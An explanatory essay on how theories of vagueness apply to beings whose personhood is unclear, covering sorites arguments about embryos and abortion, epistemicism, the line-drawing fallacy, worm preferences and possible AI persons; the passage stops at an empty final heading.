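# Vagueness and borderline persons: what theories of vagueness say about beings whose status is indeterminate

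## What does it mean for it to be vague whether something is a person?

In philosophy, a word or concept is vague when it has borderline cases and no apparent sharp boundary. "Bald" and "tall" are the standard examples, and "person" seems to be vague too. An ordinary adult human is a person and a single skin cell is not, but embryos, some animals and perhaps some future AI systems are hard to classify. Their classification matters because law and most moral theories forbid killing or using a person in circumstances where they would allow it for other things. Philosophers developed the main theories of vagueness mostly with words like "heap" in mind, and it matters which theory one applies to "person".

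Dougherty, in *Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics*, describes a zygote (a single fertilised cell) that grows in an artificial incubator into a child able to survive on its own. Through a powerful enough microscope, we would see it grow in small steps as cells divide and specialise. At some point people come to give the growing human a higher moral standing than a cat. Dougherty asks whether it gains that standing at a particular millisecond, and whether particular strands of protein have to bind first. Suppose someone keeps a complete record of what happens in the incubator, including every cell division, the first heartbeat, the first electrical activity in the brain and the first response to a sound. This observer does not seem to be missing any fact about the cells. Yet it is not obvious that they could tell from the record when a person was first there, and it is hard to think of a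 further entry that would settle it.

Most unclear cases are relative borderline cases, which are unclear only given a certain means of finding out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry has the example of a boy whose mother cannot tell by looking whether he is obese. She can work out his body mass index and, if that leaves the matter open, turn to a weight-for-height chart. An absolute borderline case is one that no possible method could settle, and the entry gives the moment at which a fertilised egg becomes a person as an example.

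Calling a case indeterminate can be premature. An anatomist can find where a snake's tail begins by tracing down from the rib cage, even though the question may sound unanswerable. A discovery about the brain might one day settle whether an embryo is a person in a similar way, but only for people who already think the brain is what matters, and many do not.

### Ignorance, ambiguity and generality

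A borderline case is one to which a concept neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply, even for someone who knows all the ordinary facts. That last condition separates vagueness from ordinary ignorance. To call a matter indeterminate is to say that nothing settles it either way. Theories of vagueness disagree about what this amounts to, so it is best to use the word without building a theory into it. Some philosophers do build one in. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* counts a threshold as vague only if the unclarity is metaphysical and would remain for someone who knew everything about the beings in question. Anyone who thinks that vagueness is a kind of ignorance would object to that definition from the start.

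An ambiguous word has more than one meaning, and a speaker can remove the ambiguity by saying which one she meant. "Child", for example, can mean anyone's offspring or a young human. "Person" is ambiguous too. Lawyers use it for corporations, which can own property, make contracts and sue, as *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) notes. In everyday talk it often just means "human being", a biological notion that the philosopher Mary Anne Warren urged people to keep apart from the moral one. Once we separate these senses, we can see that a company is a person in one sense but not in another. But a zygote remains hard to classify even after everyone has agreed to use the moral sense. A speaker also can't remove the vagueness of "child" by deciding that it means anyone under eighteen, because her listeners would take her to be using the word in a special way for a particular purpose.

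The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a test for the difference. Learning that a case is borderline lowers a speaker's confidence in what he said, whereas learning that a word has another sense, or that "judgment" has a second correct spelling, does not. For example, someone who calls Martha a woman, and then learns that she is younger than she looks and a borderline case, has a reason to take it back or at least hedge.

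Generality is also different from vagueness. A term is general when it covers many different things. "Person" covers the young and the old, and would cover intelligent Martians if there were any. "Prime number" is also general, since it covers infinitely many numbers, but it has no borderline cases.

### Which criterion, and where it stops applying

People who argue about whether an embryo is a person are usually arguing about the criterion. McBrayer's *Foetal Personhood, Vagueness and Abortion* repeats a list of candidates that includes conception, quickening (the first movements that the mother feels), viability, consciousness, birth and self-consciousness. He discusses Robert Larmer, who holds that the potential for human-like consciousness is enough, so an embryo is a full person from conception. He also discusses Michael Tooley, who holds that a person must have some permanent property,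 not merely a potential one, that makes killing that being intrinsically wrong, and concludes that even a newborn is not yet a person.

Larmer and Tooley could agree on all the cellular facts about a zygote and still disagree about whether it is a person. Larmer thinks it clearly is, and Tooley thinks it clearly is not. Neither considers it borderline, so calling the case vague would misdescribe both positions.

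The same thing happens with machines. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, start from the political philosopher John Rawls's view that a person is a being with two "moral powers", the capacity for a sense of justice and for a conception of the good. They argue that an AI system could in principle have both without being sentient, that is, without any experiences that feel good or bad to it. Such a system would clearly be a person by their criterion and clearly not be one by any criterion that requires sentience. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) acknowledges controversy over whether sentience or moral agency is sufficient without the other. This disagreement is about which property counts and does not yet involve vagueness.

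Vagueness arises when someone applies a criterion for personhood. Self-awareness grows in a child over months and years. A fetus's chance of surviving outside the womb rises by the week and depends on the hospital. Even birth takes hours. Whichever criterion one chooses, at some stages it will be unclear whether it is met yet. The sorites argument relies on this unclarity to move from a clear case to an absurd conclusion by steps too small to matter.

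A criterion can also have a vague boundary when nothing in it comes in degrees. Dougherty's example is responsibility. Suppose that a model responsible person has several capacities, such as rationality, self-government and the ability to act on ethical reasons, and that Jones has some of them but not others. Jones is a borderline case even if each capacity is simply present or absent. Warren's account of personhood has a similar structure. She named five marks (consciousness, reasoning, self-motivated activity, language and self-awareness) but did not specify which combination a person needs.

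If the parties to a dispute keep giving reasons and neither would accept "in between" as an answer, they probably disagree about the criterion. Dougherty has a one-year-old cat, Cornelius, who is losing interest in string. Two people might briefly disagree over whether he is still a kitten, but they would soon agree that he is somewhere in between. Larmer and Tooley will never settle on that answer in their dispute.

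The sign is not infallible. John Locke imagined a prince and a cobbler who wake up with each other's memories, and philosophers have argued ever since about which man is which. W. V. O. Quine suspected that there was nothing to argue about, since nobody had ever had to choose between "same body" and "same memories" and past usage fits both. If he was right, at least one dispute over a criterion arises only because the meaning of "same person" is unsettled. But the dispute between Larmer and Tooley doesn't seem to be like that, since each thinks the other is making a moral mistake and can say what it is.

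### Borderline cases of borderline cases

Adding a third category of borderline persons, between persons and non-persons, does not remove the vagueness in the incubator case, because it is also vague on which day the embryo would enter that category. Similarly, twilight lies between day and night, but nobody can say exactly when it starts. Vagueness about where the borderline cases begin and end is called higher-order vagueness. Adding more categories does not help, because the boundaries of each new one are vague too.

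Critics ask philosophers who ground personhood in some amount of a capacity why they chose that amount and not slightly less. The usual reply is that the threshold is vague, which is no worse than the vagueness of "tall". *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* argues that this reply fails because the range of borderline cases must itself have cutoffs, or it would spread over the whole scale. Two beings that differ by almost nothing would then fall on opposite sides of a cutoff. Someone who accepts higher-order vagueness can deny that the range must have cutoffs, since "tall" has no sharp edge and yet not everybody is tall. The practical side of the objection is harder to answer, because anyone with a special rule for borderline persons has to apply it to some beings and withhold it from others that are nearly the same.

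Some philosophers doubt that higher-order vagueness exists. Diana Raffman takes it as evidence against it that ordinary speakers never mention borderline borderline cases. The standard reply is that people rarely say "I know that I know that I know" either, and such sentences are confusing but not meaningless. Kit Fine's recent view is more radical. He holds that a series running from clear non-books to clear books is enough to show that "book" is vague, but that no item in the series is borderline in itself, much as nothing is heavy except in a gravitational field. An embryo would then be a borderline person only relative to a range of cases, such as the one from cell to child.

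### Persons, preference-holders and principals

A being has moral status when it matters morally for its own sake, so that there are reasons to treat it well that do not depend on how this affects anyone else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Grounds of Moral Status*, the highest grade brings a very strong presumption against killing the being or experimenting on it. Some philosophers add strong reasons to aid it and to treat it fairly. "Person" here means a being with the full moral status of a typical adult human. This definition does not specify what gives a being that status, so Larmer and Tooley can both accept it. A rabbit may have moral status without being a person. A society may also decide to treat a being as if it were a person because doing otherwise would have bad effects on other people, but that reason does not make the being a person.

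A preference-holder is anything that has preferences, and it may be very simple. *Caenorhabditis elegans* is a microscopic worm with 302 neurons. Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023), in *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, tested it with the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, a tool from economics. The axiom treats choices as revealing preferences and requires that those preferences not contradict one another. If a shopper picks basket A when she could have had something better than basket B, she shows that she prefers A to B. If at other prices she shows that she prefers B to A, no single set of preferences can explain both choices. Contradictions that arise through a chain of choices also violate the axiom.

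The researchers held single worms in a tiny device with channels, offered them good and mediocre bacteria in varying relative amounts, and measured their eating electrically. The worms' choices met the conditions. In *C. elegans food choice exhibits effort discounting-like behavior*, Millet, Faumont and colleagues (2025) report another resemblance to human choosers, who tend to value a reward less when it takes more work to get.

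Katzen and colleagues say only that the worm behaves "as if" it maximised something, and they point out that consistent choosing does not establish any reasoning behind it. Whether the worm has preferences depends partly on the criterion, since some people will require feeling or thought as well as consistency. But even if consistency is enough, the boundary is vague. Economists have an index for how badly a chooser violates the axiom, and it is hard to see at which value a creature would stop having preferences and merely react. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* points out that the worm's network is already fully mapped, so more wiring diagrams seem unlikely to help.

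However one answers, hardly anyone would call the worm a person. Harry Frankfurt gave a well-known reason why wanting things is not enough. According to Pomona College's summary of his 1971 paper, a person is a being that wants certain of its own desires to be the ones that move it to act. Frankfurt called creatures that have desires but lack this concern "wantons", and he counted all non-human animals and young children among them. His criterion is hard to accept for young children, because most people think they have full moral standing. One can agree that having preferences is not enough to be a person without accepting Frankfurt's account of what else is needed.

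A principal is a being whose instructions or preferences an agent is meant to serve, as a lawyer serves a client or a guardian serves a ward. A principal need not be a person, since a kennel keeper can serve the preferences of a dog. An agent can also affect people and other beings with preferences who are not its principals.

### The beings in question

Several kinds of being give trouble, and for different reasons.

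- The embryo and the fetus gain capacities gradually. By most criteria other than conception they pass through an unclear stage.
- A human being with severe dementia loses capacities gradually. Most people regard such a patient as clearly a person, and Lenart (2014) criticises a widespread conception of personhood for shutting out people with dementia along with newborns and patients in vegetative states. The unclear matter may instead be whether this is still the same person as before, or which of the patient's preferences to follow.
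- An animal with a very simple nervous system, such as the worm, is a borderline preference-holder and not a serious candidate for personhood. There may also be an unclear zone in whether such an animal is conscious at all.
- An AI system may have some of the relevant capacities and lack others. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think that present systems do not have the two moral powers and that future ones would most likely get them only by deliberate design. They also tie the powers to a life that lasts, so that a copy of a model which runs for a few minutes could perhaps be sentient but is much less likely to be a person.
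- Partly merged minds are mostly a matter for thought experiments. If a surgeon joined two brains fibre by fibre, there would be no doubt that somebody was there. The doubt would be about how many.

Philosophers disagree about what it means for the embryo in the incubator to be a borderline person on a given day. Epistemicists hold that "person" has an exact boundary and that the embryo is on one side of it, though we cannot know which. Supervaluationists hold that the word has many admissible exact meanings, called sharpenings, and that the embryo is borderline because it counts as a person on some of them and not on others. Degree theorists say that "the embryo is a person" is true to a degree between 0 and 1.

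## Does gradual development show that no line can be drawn?

A human being develops from a fertilised egg without any sudden leap. Some people conclude from this that a person must exist from conception, because any later starting point looks arbitrary. Others conclude that the concept of a person is too confused to be useful in ethics. Both conclusions rest on the sorites argument, named after the Greek word for "heap". One grain of wheat is not a heap, and adding one grain never seems to turn a non-heap into a heap, so it appears that no number of grains makes a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* explains that this is a paradox because apparently true premises lead, by apparently uncontroversial reasoning, to an apparently false conclusion.

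### The argument in both directions

McBrayer runs the argument on a human being, H, who is sixteen years old. In steps of one second, it goes like this:

1. H is a person at the age of sixteen.
2. If H is a person at one moment, H was already a person one second earlier.
3. So H was a person one second before turning sixteen.
4. Repeating step 2 for every earlier second, H was a person at conception.

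He then runs it forwards:

1. H is not a person at conception.
2. If H is not a person at one moment, H is still not a person one second later.
3. So H is not a person one second after conception.
4. Repeating step 2 for every later second, H is not a person at the age of sixteen.

Both arguments look valid, meaning that their conclusions must be true if their premises are. Each repetition uses only the rule that "A" and "if A then B" together give "B". There are roughly 530 million repetitions, but a computer could write them all out. The starting points also look true, at least to anyone who doubts that a fertilised egg is a person, and it is hard to believe that one second of growth could turn a non-person into a person. Yet each argument's conclusion contradicts the other's starting point.

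In ordinary logic, step 2 is the same claim in both arguments, since each version rules out that H is a non-person at one moment and a person a second later. The arguments therefore involve three claims that cannot all be true: a fertilised egg is not a person, a sixteen-year-old is a person, and no single second turns a non-person into a person. The backward argument uses the second and third claims to reject the first, while the forward argument uses the first and third to reject the second. Most people want to keep the first two claims, so they have to find fault with the third. A few logicians instead question whether one may chain so many valid steps together.

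Dougherty has a version of the argument for the zygote in his incubator that does not use the word "person" at all. It has three premises:

1. It is permissible to end the life of the single-celled zygote rather than that of a cat.
2. If it is permissible to end the life of some being rather than that of a cat, it is still permissible after the being has developed for another millisecond.
3. The zygote will develop, in a continuous process, into a three-year-old child.

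It follows that one may kill a three-year-old child to spare a cat, which nobody accepts. Someone who thinks the zygote already matters more than a cat will reject the first premise, but anyone else has to explain what is wrong with the second.

### Is "person" too vague for ethics?

Lee Kerckhove and Sara Waller argued in *Fetal Personhood and the Sorites Paradox* (1998) that the abortion debate should stop asking whether the fetus is a person. On McBrayer's reconstruction, their first premise is that a word is useful in ethics only if it is precise or the sorites paradox has a solution. They then claim that "person" is not precise and that the paradox has no solution, and conclude that the word is useless in ethics and irrelevant to whether abortion is permissible. They defend the first premise by saying that, while the paradox is unsolved, a vague word lets us prove contradictory things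 about the same being, and that a moral decision based on such a word would be incoherent.

They also argue that nobody can make "person" precise in a satisfactory way. Clinton Wilcox, an opponent of abortion, summarises this argument in his reply, Secular Pro-Life's *The Sorites Paradox as it Pertains to Personhood*. A physical criterion, such as viability or the number of cells, changes by small steps, so a new sorites begins. If the criterion is non-physical, such as having an intrinsic dignity, no observation can confirm or refute the claim that a fetus meets it. Wilcox objects that the argument against non-physical criteria begs the question, because it assumes that we can only know what we can physically measure.

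McBrayer argues against the first premise. It is a claim about every word, so a single counterexample refutes it, and his first is "abuse". If saying a certain number of cruel things to a child is not verbal abuse, saying one more does not seem to make it abuse, and the same problem arises with how hard a parent hits. But it would be absurd to drop the word from our moral vocabulary for that reason. "Reckless driving" is also vague, because one more mile per hour never seems to make a safe speed reckless. So are "self-defence" and "competence", which matters when we decide whether a child or a patient may choose for herself. He adds "promiscuous" and "race", which are weaker examples, since plenty of people think ethics would do better without the first, and the second is contested on other grounds.

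The reply succeeds against the premise as it stands. Kerckhove and Waller could retreat to the narrower claim that a vague word is useful only in clear cases, and that the abortion debate is about unclear ones. This claim has some merit, since even without a theory of vagueness we can see that breaking a child's arm is abuse, but people disagree about the status of an embryo at ten weeks. McBrayer himself grants, when he tries applying supervaluationism to "person", that sorting the clear cases leaves out the ones that matter most to the debate.

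But the narrower claim is not enough to establish their conclusion. A judge deciding whether a harsh punishment amounted to abuse may also face an unclear case. She can still compare it with clear cases on either side, and she would do worse without the concept of abuse. And even if the concept of personhood does not settle the question at ten weeks, it can still be decisive at thirty, if the fetus is clearly a person by then.

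Kerckhove and Waller noticed that their argument also counts against the words "table" and "book". They answered that we can define such words by stipulation, since no ethical worries arise. McBrayer points out that the sorites is a problem of logic, which remains even when the subject is unimportant. If vagueness makes a concept incoherent, then nothing is a book and no one is a person, not even a sixteen-year-old. "Permissible" would be incoherent too, as Dougherty's incubator argument shows, so giving up talk of persons would not make the abortion debate coherent.

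A concept can be coherent even if no one has solved a paradox that involves it. Zeno argued that a fast runner can never overtake a tortoise that has a head start. Mathematicians took some two thousand years to say clearly what was wrong with this argument, and in the meantime people were right to go on believing that runners overtake tortoises.

### The line-drawing fallacy

The line-drawing fallacy, which Wilcox calls the continuum fallacy, is to conclude from the fact that nobody can draw a non-arbitrary line between two things either that there is no real difference between them or that the line must lie at one end. Neither conclusion follows. When a man stops shaving, his stubble gradually becomes a beard, and no particular day is the first day of the beard. Yet he was clean-shaven at the start and bearded at the end, and it would be silly to say that he had a beard from the first hour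 because every later starting point is arbitrary.

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson made the point about abortion in 1971. An acorn also grows gradually into an oak, she observed, but it does not follow that an acorn is an oak or that we should call it one. She thought we would probably have to agree that the fetus becomes a person well before birth, and objected only to using the lack of a line as proof that it is a person from conception.

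Prijić-Samaržija (2004), in *Embryo Experimentation and Sorites Paradoxes*, distinguishes three senses in which people call development after fertilisation continuous. Some mean that the same genetically fixed individual is there throughout. Biology does not support this, because an embryo can split into twins until about two weeks, and two embryos can fuse into one at around the sixth day. Others accept that changes occur but deny that any is important. They would have to explain why it doesn't matter that twinning stops being possible, or that the connections of the cerebral cortex begin to form, which she dates to about the twenty-fourth week.

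The only remaining meaning of "no line can be drawn" is that development is gradual and no single moment stands out. Nearly everyone accepts this, but it doesn't support choosing fertilisation as the start of personhood. By the same reasoning, a man would go bald when he lost his first hair, and adolescence would begin at conception.

The backward sorites doesn't stop at conception. Fertilisation takes about 24 hours, so one can keep stepping back, second by second, from the completed zygote to an egg that a sperm has just entered. If small steps were all that mattered, the unfertilised egg would be a person too. Opponents of drawing the line at conception often use this as a refutation. Wertheimer (1971), in *Understanding the Abortion Argument*, thinks the refutation fails because defenders of conception have a separate reason for stopping there. Without one, he says, their argument would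 be no better than using the vagueness of "bald" to prove that Richard Nixon had no hair.

Some opponents of abortion use the forward series as a slippery slope. They argue that if abortion is permissible soon after conception, it is permissible a little later, and so on until just before birth; since it is not permissible then, it never was. Asgeirsson, in *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy*, notes that this solves the paradox by rejecting its first premise while keeping the claim about small steps. Applied generally, that approach would leave nothing permissible, because one can build such a series for any permissible act. He accepts that some slippery slope arguments are respectable, but these rely on evidence that accepting one practice will lead people to accept another, and they need no premise about small steps.

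The fallacy is just as tempting in the other direction. Suppose someone holds that a person must be self-aware, notices that self-awareness grows over several years, and concludes that a child becomes a person only when the growth is complete, perhaps at five. The absence of a first moment of self-awareness does not show that a three-year-old lacks it. And if the forward argument worked, it would continue past five and imply that a sixteen-year-old is not a person, just as the backward argument continues past conception.

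Not everyone who dates the start of personhood very early or very late makes this mistake. Tooley's conclusion about newborns comes from his criterion for personhood, and would depend on that criterion even if children developed in sudden jumps.

### Reasons for conception that do not rest on small steps

Wertheimer takes fertilisation seriously because, if one traces a human body back in time, the zygote is the first thing that could count as the start of that physical object. A sperm or an egg alone could not, he says, any more than a sodium atom alone could be salt. This gives the backward series a place to stop, but it does not show that the first stage of a human body already has the moral standing of an adult. The acorn comparison applies here too, since an acorn is the first stage of an oak but is not yet an oak tree.

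Wilcox goes further and concedes that a common argument on his own side commits the continuum fallacy. That argument gets an opponent to accept that a newborn is a person, then asks about the day before birth, and the day before that. His own defence is that a being is a person because of its nature, the kind of thing it is, and that a thing either has a human nature or does not. On this view, a severely disabled human being has that nature as much as anyone else. For readers who doubt that natures exist, he suggests human DNA as a substitute.

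Having human DNA cannot be the criterion, because a skin cell has human DNA and is not a person. Someone who draws the line at fertilisation has to say that the zygote is a whole living human organism and the skin cell is not. That distinction is reasonable, though it may not be perfectly sharp, since fertilisation takes about a day and the embryo can later split into twins. But the main dispute is over whether being a human organism is enough for full moral status. That is a disagreement about the criterion, and pointing out the line-drawing fallacy does not settle it.

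Wertheimer also describes a challenge that is less open to the charge of fallacy than the sorites, because it does not depend on a chain of small steps. The challenge involves a baby born in the twenty-fifth week and now in an incubator, and a fetus in the thirty-seventh week of pregnancy. The fetus is physically more developed. Someone who thinks that personhood begins at birth needs to explain what difference between the two could justify killing the fetus but not the baby.

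Wertheimer's defender of conception then repeats the challenge for every pair of neighbouring stages, asking each time for a difference big enough to support the moral difference between killing and not killing. This is a sorites argument. A zygote and a three-year-old differ enormously, which can justify treating them very differently even though each pair of neighbouring stages differs by almost nothing. Insisting that some neighbouring pair must account for the whole moral difference assumes that moral status arrives all at once.

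### What gradual development does show

An article in the magazine Prospect accepts that there is no exact line between a zygote and a person and says that none is needed, just as there is none between children and adults. This is right if what makes someone a person is a capacity that grows. There will then be a period of development in which it is unclear whether a person exists yet, with clear cases before and after it. For any exact date in that period, nearby dates will be nearly as good, so whoever picks one needs a reason to have an exact date at all, as legislators often do.

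Prijić-Samaržija proposes marking out the whole unclear range and drawing the line at its edge, which she thinks is better than picking an arbitrary point. Nobody who is 160 centimetres tall counts as tall, she says, and everybody at 190 centimetres does. Likewise, if ethicists agreed that the end of twinning was what mattered, they could permit research on embryos until day 14 and forbid it afterwards. She admits that the lower limit for height could be questioned (why 160 and not 159?), but considers this arbitrariness harmless because a generous margin guards against mistakes at both limits. Her method can turn an agreed criterion into a workable rule, but we cannot use it to choose between the end of twinning and the beginnings of the cortex, which are some twenty-two weeks apart.

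Gradual development does not by itself show that the fetus is a borderline person. On a criterion such as Larmer's, which a being satisfies from conception, the later growth is the growth of a person. Wertheimer observes that if "person" were an ordinary vague word here, people would hesitate over the fetus and easily see why others decided differently. He finds that only moderates react this way, while committed liberals and conservatives hardly hesitate and baffle one another.

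If personhood depends on capacities that grow, the sorites paradox remains a problem even without the bad inferences. The claim that no single second turns a non-person into a person must be false, because it implies that a human who starts as a non-person never becomes a person. But in ordinary logic, denying the claim means saying that some second does turn a non-person into a person. Epistemicists accept this. Supervaluationists and degree theorists try to reject the claim without committing themselves to any particular second.

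## Could there be an exact but unknowable line?

According to epistemicists, the human in Dougherty's incubator becomes a person at an exact moment, and nobody can find out which moment it is. Few people find this believable at first. But it follows from principles that most of us use every day, provided that a fertilised egg is not a person and a sixteen-year-old is one. If we call the developing human H, as McBrayer does, the reasoning goes like this:

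1. At any given second, either H is a person or H is not a person. Logicians call this the law of excluded middle.
2. The sentence "H is a person" is true if H is a person, and false if H is not.
3. So at any given second the sentence is either true or false. Philosophers call this principle bivalence.
4. The sentence is false at conception and true sixteen years later.
5. So there is a last second at which it is false, and one second later it is true.

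The sorites argument depends on every step, so a single false step makes it unsound. All the other steps are true, which may be why it is so easy to accept the false one too.

The standard defence of this view is Timothy Williamson's book *Vagueness* (1994). He accepts the same result for heaps: if we take the sand away one grain at a time, at some point a single grain makes the difference, though we cannot find out which. Williamson (1997), in *Précis of 'Vagueness'*, counts it in the view's favour that it preserves ordinary logic and principles like the one in step 2, but that alone would not persuade many people. Wright (1995), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, remarked that the view would hardly seem better than a superstition without Williamson's and Roy Sorensen's attempts to explain what is puzzling about it. An epistemicist has to explain how "person" could have acquired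 a boundary that no speaker chose, and why we can't discover it.

### Why nobody could find the line

Williamson's explanation starts from the fact that a word's meaning depends partly on how people use it. The boundary of "person" depends on many small facts about usage across the whole community, most of them too slight for anyone to notice. If people had used the word a little differently, its boundary would have been slightly different.

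Suppose the boundary falls exactly nine million seconds (a little over 104 days) after conception, and Anna guesses this. If a few hundred people had spoken slightly more cautiously about pregnancy, the boundary might have fallen a minute later. Anna would not have noticed, and she would have made the same guess in the same words and been wrong. Williamson holds that a belief is knowledge only if it could not easily have been false, so Anna's correct guess is not knowledge.

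Usage affects only which of many very similar properties the word "person" stands for. A fetus would be exactly the same however people spoke, so talk cannot turn it into a person.

Hawthorne (2022) argues in *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism* that, on Williamson's account, even a good survey of usage would not reveal the line. Meaning depends on use, but no known method takes us from facts about use to an exact boundary, and some of the relevant facts would be too fine for any survey to pick up. Hawthorne is replying to an objection from the philosopher Miriam Schoenfield, who imagined Cheryl and her partner agonising over whether an abortion at 150 days is permissible. A linguistic anthropologist gives them survey data on how their community uses the word "permissible", and after a night studying it they have their answer. Schoenfield found it absurd that linguistic data could settle a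 moral question. Williamson thinks humans cannot know the line, but he leaves room for a being with far greater powers to work it out.

Williamson points out that the same explanation covers higher-order vagueness. On some days we know that no person is there yet, and on some later days we don't know this, but we can't identify the last day on which we know it.

Many people still find it incredible that our messy use of words could fix a boundary to the second. An epistemicist can answer that many small influences often produce an exact result that nobody intended, such as the average height of a country's adults. But we know how to calculate an average, whereas nobody has shown how usage would yield an exact boundary for "person". *Indeterminate Oughts* (Williams 2017) raises a further difficulty for moral words. If "permissible" keeps its reference when usage shifts, as Williams thinks,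 then Williamson's explanation cannot apply to it. Domosławski (2022), however, defends an epistemicist account of moral terms.

Some permanent ignorance has nothing to do with how we use words, and Hawthorne's example is consciousness. We may be unable to tell whether certain creatures are conscious, but many philosophers think that "conscious" refers to one fundamental phenomenon, and would still refer to it if we used the word slightly differently. If so, our ignorance is like not knowing a rod's length to the nearest nanometre, and on Williamson's account it is not vagueness. Someone who thinks that a fetus becomes a person when it becomes conscious could therefore believe in an exact line without being an epistemicist about vague words.

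### The building in spring

Kerckhove and Waller dismissed epistemicism because accepting that we cannot know when a fetus becomes a person does not tell us what a person is. McBrayer replies with an analogy. A businessman owns a dilapidated building and has permission to blow it up. He knows that it is empty all winter and full of children and homeless people in summer. They arrive on some day in spring, but he doesn't know which. He may blow up the building in winter but not in summer, and doing so in spring would be an unnecessary moral risk.

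McBrayer then supposes, for illustration, that a fetus is clearly not a person in the first trimester and clearly is one in the third. The second trimester corresponds to spring. He denies that this is an argument from ignorance, because we know that a person begins to exist at some moment in the second trimester.

This answers Kerckhove and Waller, since a line can matter to a decision even if nobody can locate it. The analogy is less useful for abortion. The businessman could send someone in to look, or wait until the next winter with little loss, but a pregnant woman can do neither. Waiting takes her from the doubtful period into the clear one, and continuing the pregnancy may be a great burden to her. So the word "unnecessary" in McBrayer's verdict about the building does not automatically apply to abortion.

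### A last thermostat without preferences

The reasoning about persons also works for preferences. A long series could begin with a thermostat and end with an adult human, with each member differing from the one before by a single small change, such as one more stored number or connection. The thermostat turns on the heating when the room gets too cold, but hardly anyone would say that it literally prefers warm rooms. Later members would include devices that adjust their behaviour based on its results, then something about as complicated as the worm with 302 neurons, then something like a mouse. By bivalence, the series contains a last member without preferences, and the next one has them.

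An engineer with complete wiring diagrams for the whole series could not find the pair where the boundary falls. On Williamson's account, a slight change in how economists, dog owners and programmers use the word "prefer" would have moved the boundary to a different pair.

Epistemicism leaves open which sense of "preference" to use. If consistent choice is enough, the exact boundary falls at one point in the series, and if feeling is also necessary, it falls at another, probably much further along. The level of complexity at which the boundary falls might also depend on how we build the series, for example on whether we add memory or flexible behaviour first. Epistemicists would say that the worm either has preferences or does not, and that we might never know which, even after agreeing on a criterion.

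### From sharp obligations to sharp persons

The philosopher Alexander Pruss reaches an exact line from a claim about morality. In a blog post, he argues roughly as follows:

1. Moral obligation overrides every other consideration about how to act, including personal convenience.
2. If "obligation" had several admissible sharpenings, each of them would have to override everything else.
3. Only one thing can override everything else. So "obligation" has only one admissible sharpening, and any vagueness about it is ignorance.
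4. We owe persons a kind of respect that we do not owe to other things. If there were no fact about whether some being is a person, there would be no fact about whether we have these obligations to it.
5. So there is always a fact about whether a being is a person.

Pruss thinks the argument may extend to every vague word. If he promises to become bald and has a little hair left, he is obligated to remove some of it if and only if he is not yet bald. So if there is an exact fact about whether he is obligated, there must also be one about whether he is bald.

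He raises the objection that "overrides" may be vague too, and that each sharpening of "obligation" may override everything else in its own matching sense. He answers that this would mean giving up his bold starting idea, that morality comes above everything. But that idea is mainly about how morality compares with things like convenience. Two sharpenings of "obligation" that disagree only about a few seconds of a pregnancy could both rank far above convenience, and it is not clear why one would also have to rank above the other.

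Step 4 is also open to doubt. Williams points out that a moral theory might include a rule for borderline cases, such as that a prohibition lapses when it is borderline whether it applies. Vagueness about who is a person would then make what we owe them vague only where it is unclear whether a case is borderline. Pruss also rejects non-standard logics with a joke, so his argument does not address degree theories.

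### Can an obligation bind us if nobody could discover it?

If there is an exact line between persons and non-persons, then in some cases ending a pregnancy is permissible at one second and wrong at the next, and nobody could ever know it. Dougherty's *Vague Value* (2013) considers how much you must spend on a taxi to keep a promise to be punctual. Epistemicists would say there is an exact amount, but it seems that no reflection or debate could discover it. Some philosophers hold that moral facts must be able to guide action. On this view, if you must take the taxi when it costs less than $35.41, you should be able to take it because of that fact, and you can't if the fact is unknowable.

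Constantinescu, in *Moral Vagueness*, thinks this version of the objection is too weak, because people often have to act on beliefs that fall short of knowledge, so he puts the problem in terms of justification. His example is Abe, a psychotherapist who has promised his family not to work at the weekend and then gets a desperate call from a patient. It is clear that Abe may spend an hour with the patient and that he may not spend the whole day. Suppose the exact limit is four hours, so that one nanosecond more would be wrong. According to the moral realists Constantinescu criticises, this fact gives Abe a reason to leave on time. He replies that a reason must be able to justify what a person does, at least if that person reasons as well as possible, and no improvement in Abe's reasoning would reveal the exact limit. Constantinescu finds the idea of a reason that could never be anyone's reason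 almost empty.

Hawthorne answers that epistemicism is not the only theory that leads to unknowable moral truths. He borrows Schoenfield's example of Darryl, who is watching his two-year-old daughter in a park. Darryl may look away for one second but not for five minutes. By ordinary logic, there is some number of seconds for which he may look away, but not one second longer. Nobody can know what that number is, so there is a moral truth that nobody can know. Supervaluationists accept these steps too. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to give up one of the plain claims about Darryl or a standard rule of inference. Some logicians do reject such rules, but Hawthorne complains that Dougherty and Constantinescu don't offer an alternative.

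The reply is good against anybody who wants to keep ordinary logic, but it does not show that epistemicists are no worse off than supervaluationists. A supervaluationist can agree that some second is the last permissible one while denying that there is a fact about which one it is. Unlike an epistemicist, she does not have to say that some doctors, by acting on a particular day, violated a duty that was hidden from everyone.

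Hawthorne also holds that an unknowable truth can be useful in practice. Someone who cannot know whether an act is wrong can still fear that it is, think it fairly likely, and take precautions, just as drivers slow down near a school without knowing whether a child is about to run out. Nobody can act on an unknowable truth as a known fact, but he sees no reason to think that truths can guide us only in that way.

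Another complaint is that exact lines make morality unfair. Constantinescu imagines Mia, who can see every moral boundary. She praises Abe for leaving one nanosecond before the limit, and would have blamed him if he had left one nanosecond after it. Hawthorne agrees that treating the two cases so differently would be wrong, but denies that an exact line requires it. Abe would not deserve much praise for leaving just in time, because for all he knew he was acting wrongly. Nor would he deserve much blame for leaving just too late, since he would not have known that he was acting wrongly.

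Dougherty raises the related worry that if so little separates a permissible act from an impermissible one, the difference may matter less than we thought. Hawthorne is willing to consider this. He suggests that when the last living creature in a world dies, the world's value may fall smoothly, without a sudden drop at the exact instant when "dead" starts to apply. If the same is true at the beginning of life, a fetus's moral importance could rise smoothly through the second when "person" starts to apply, and that second would not be very significant. This would weaken McBrayer's warning about the second trimester, which depends on something momentous happening at a moment we cannot identify.

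### Acting on ordinary ignorance

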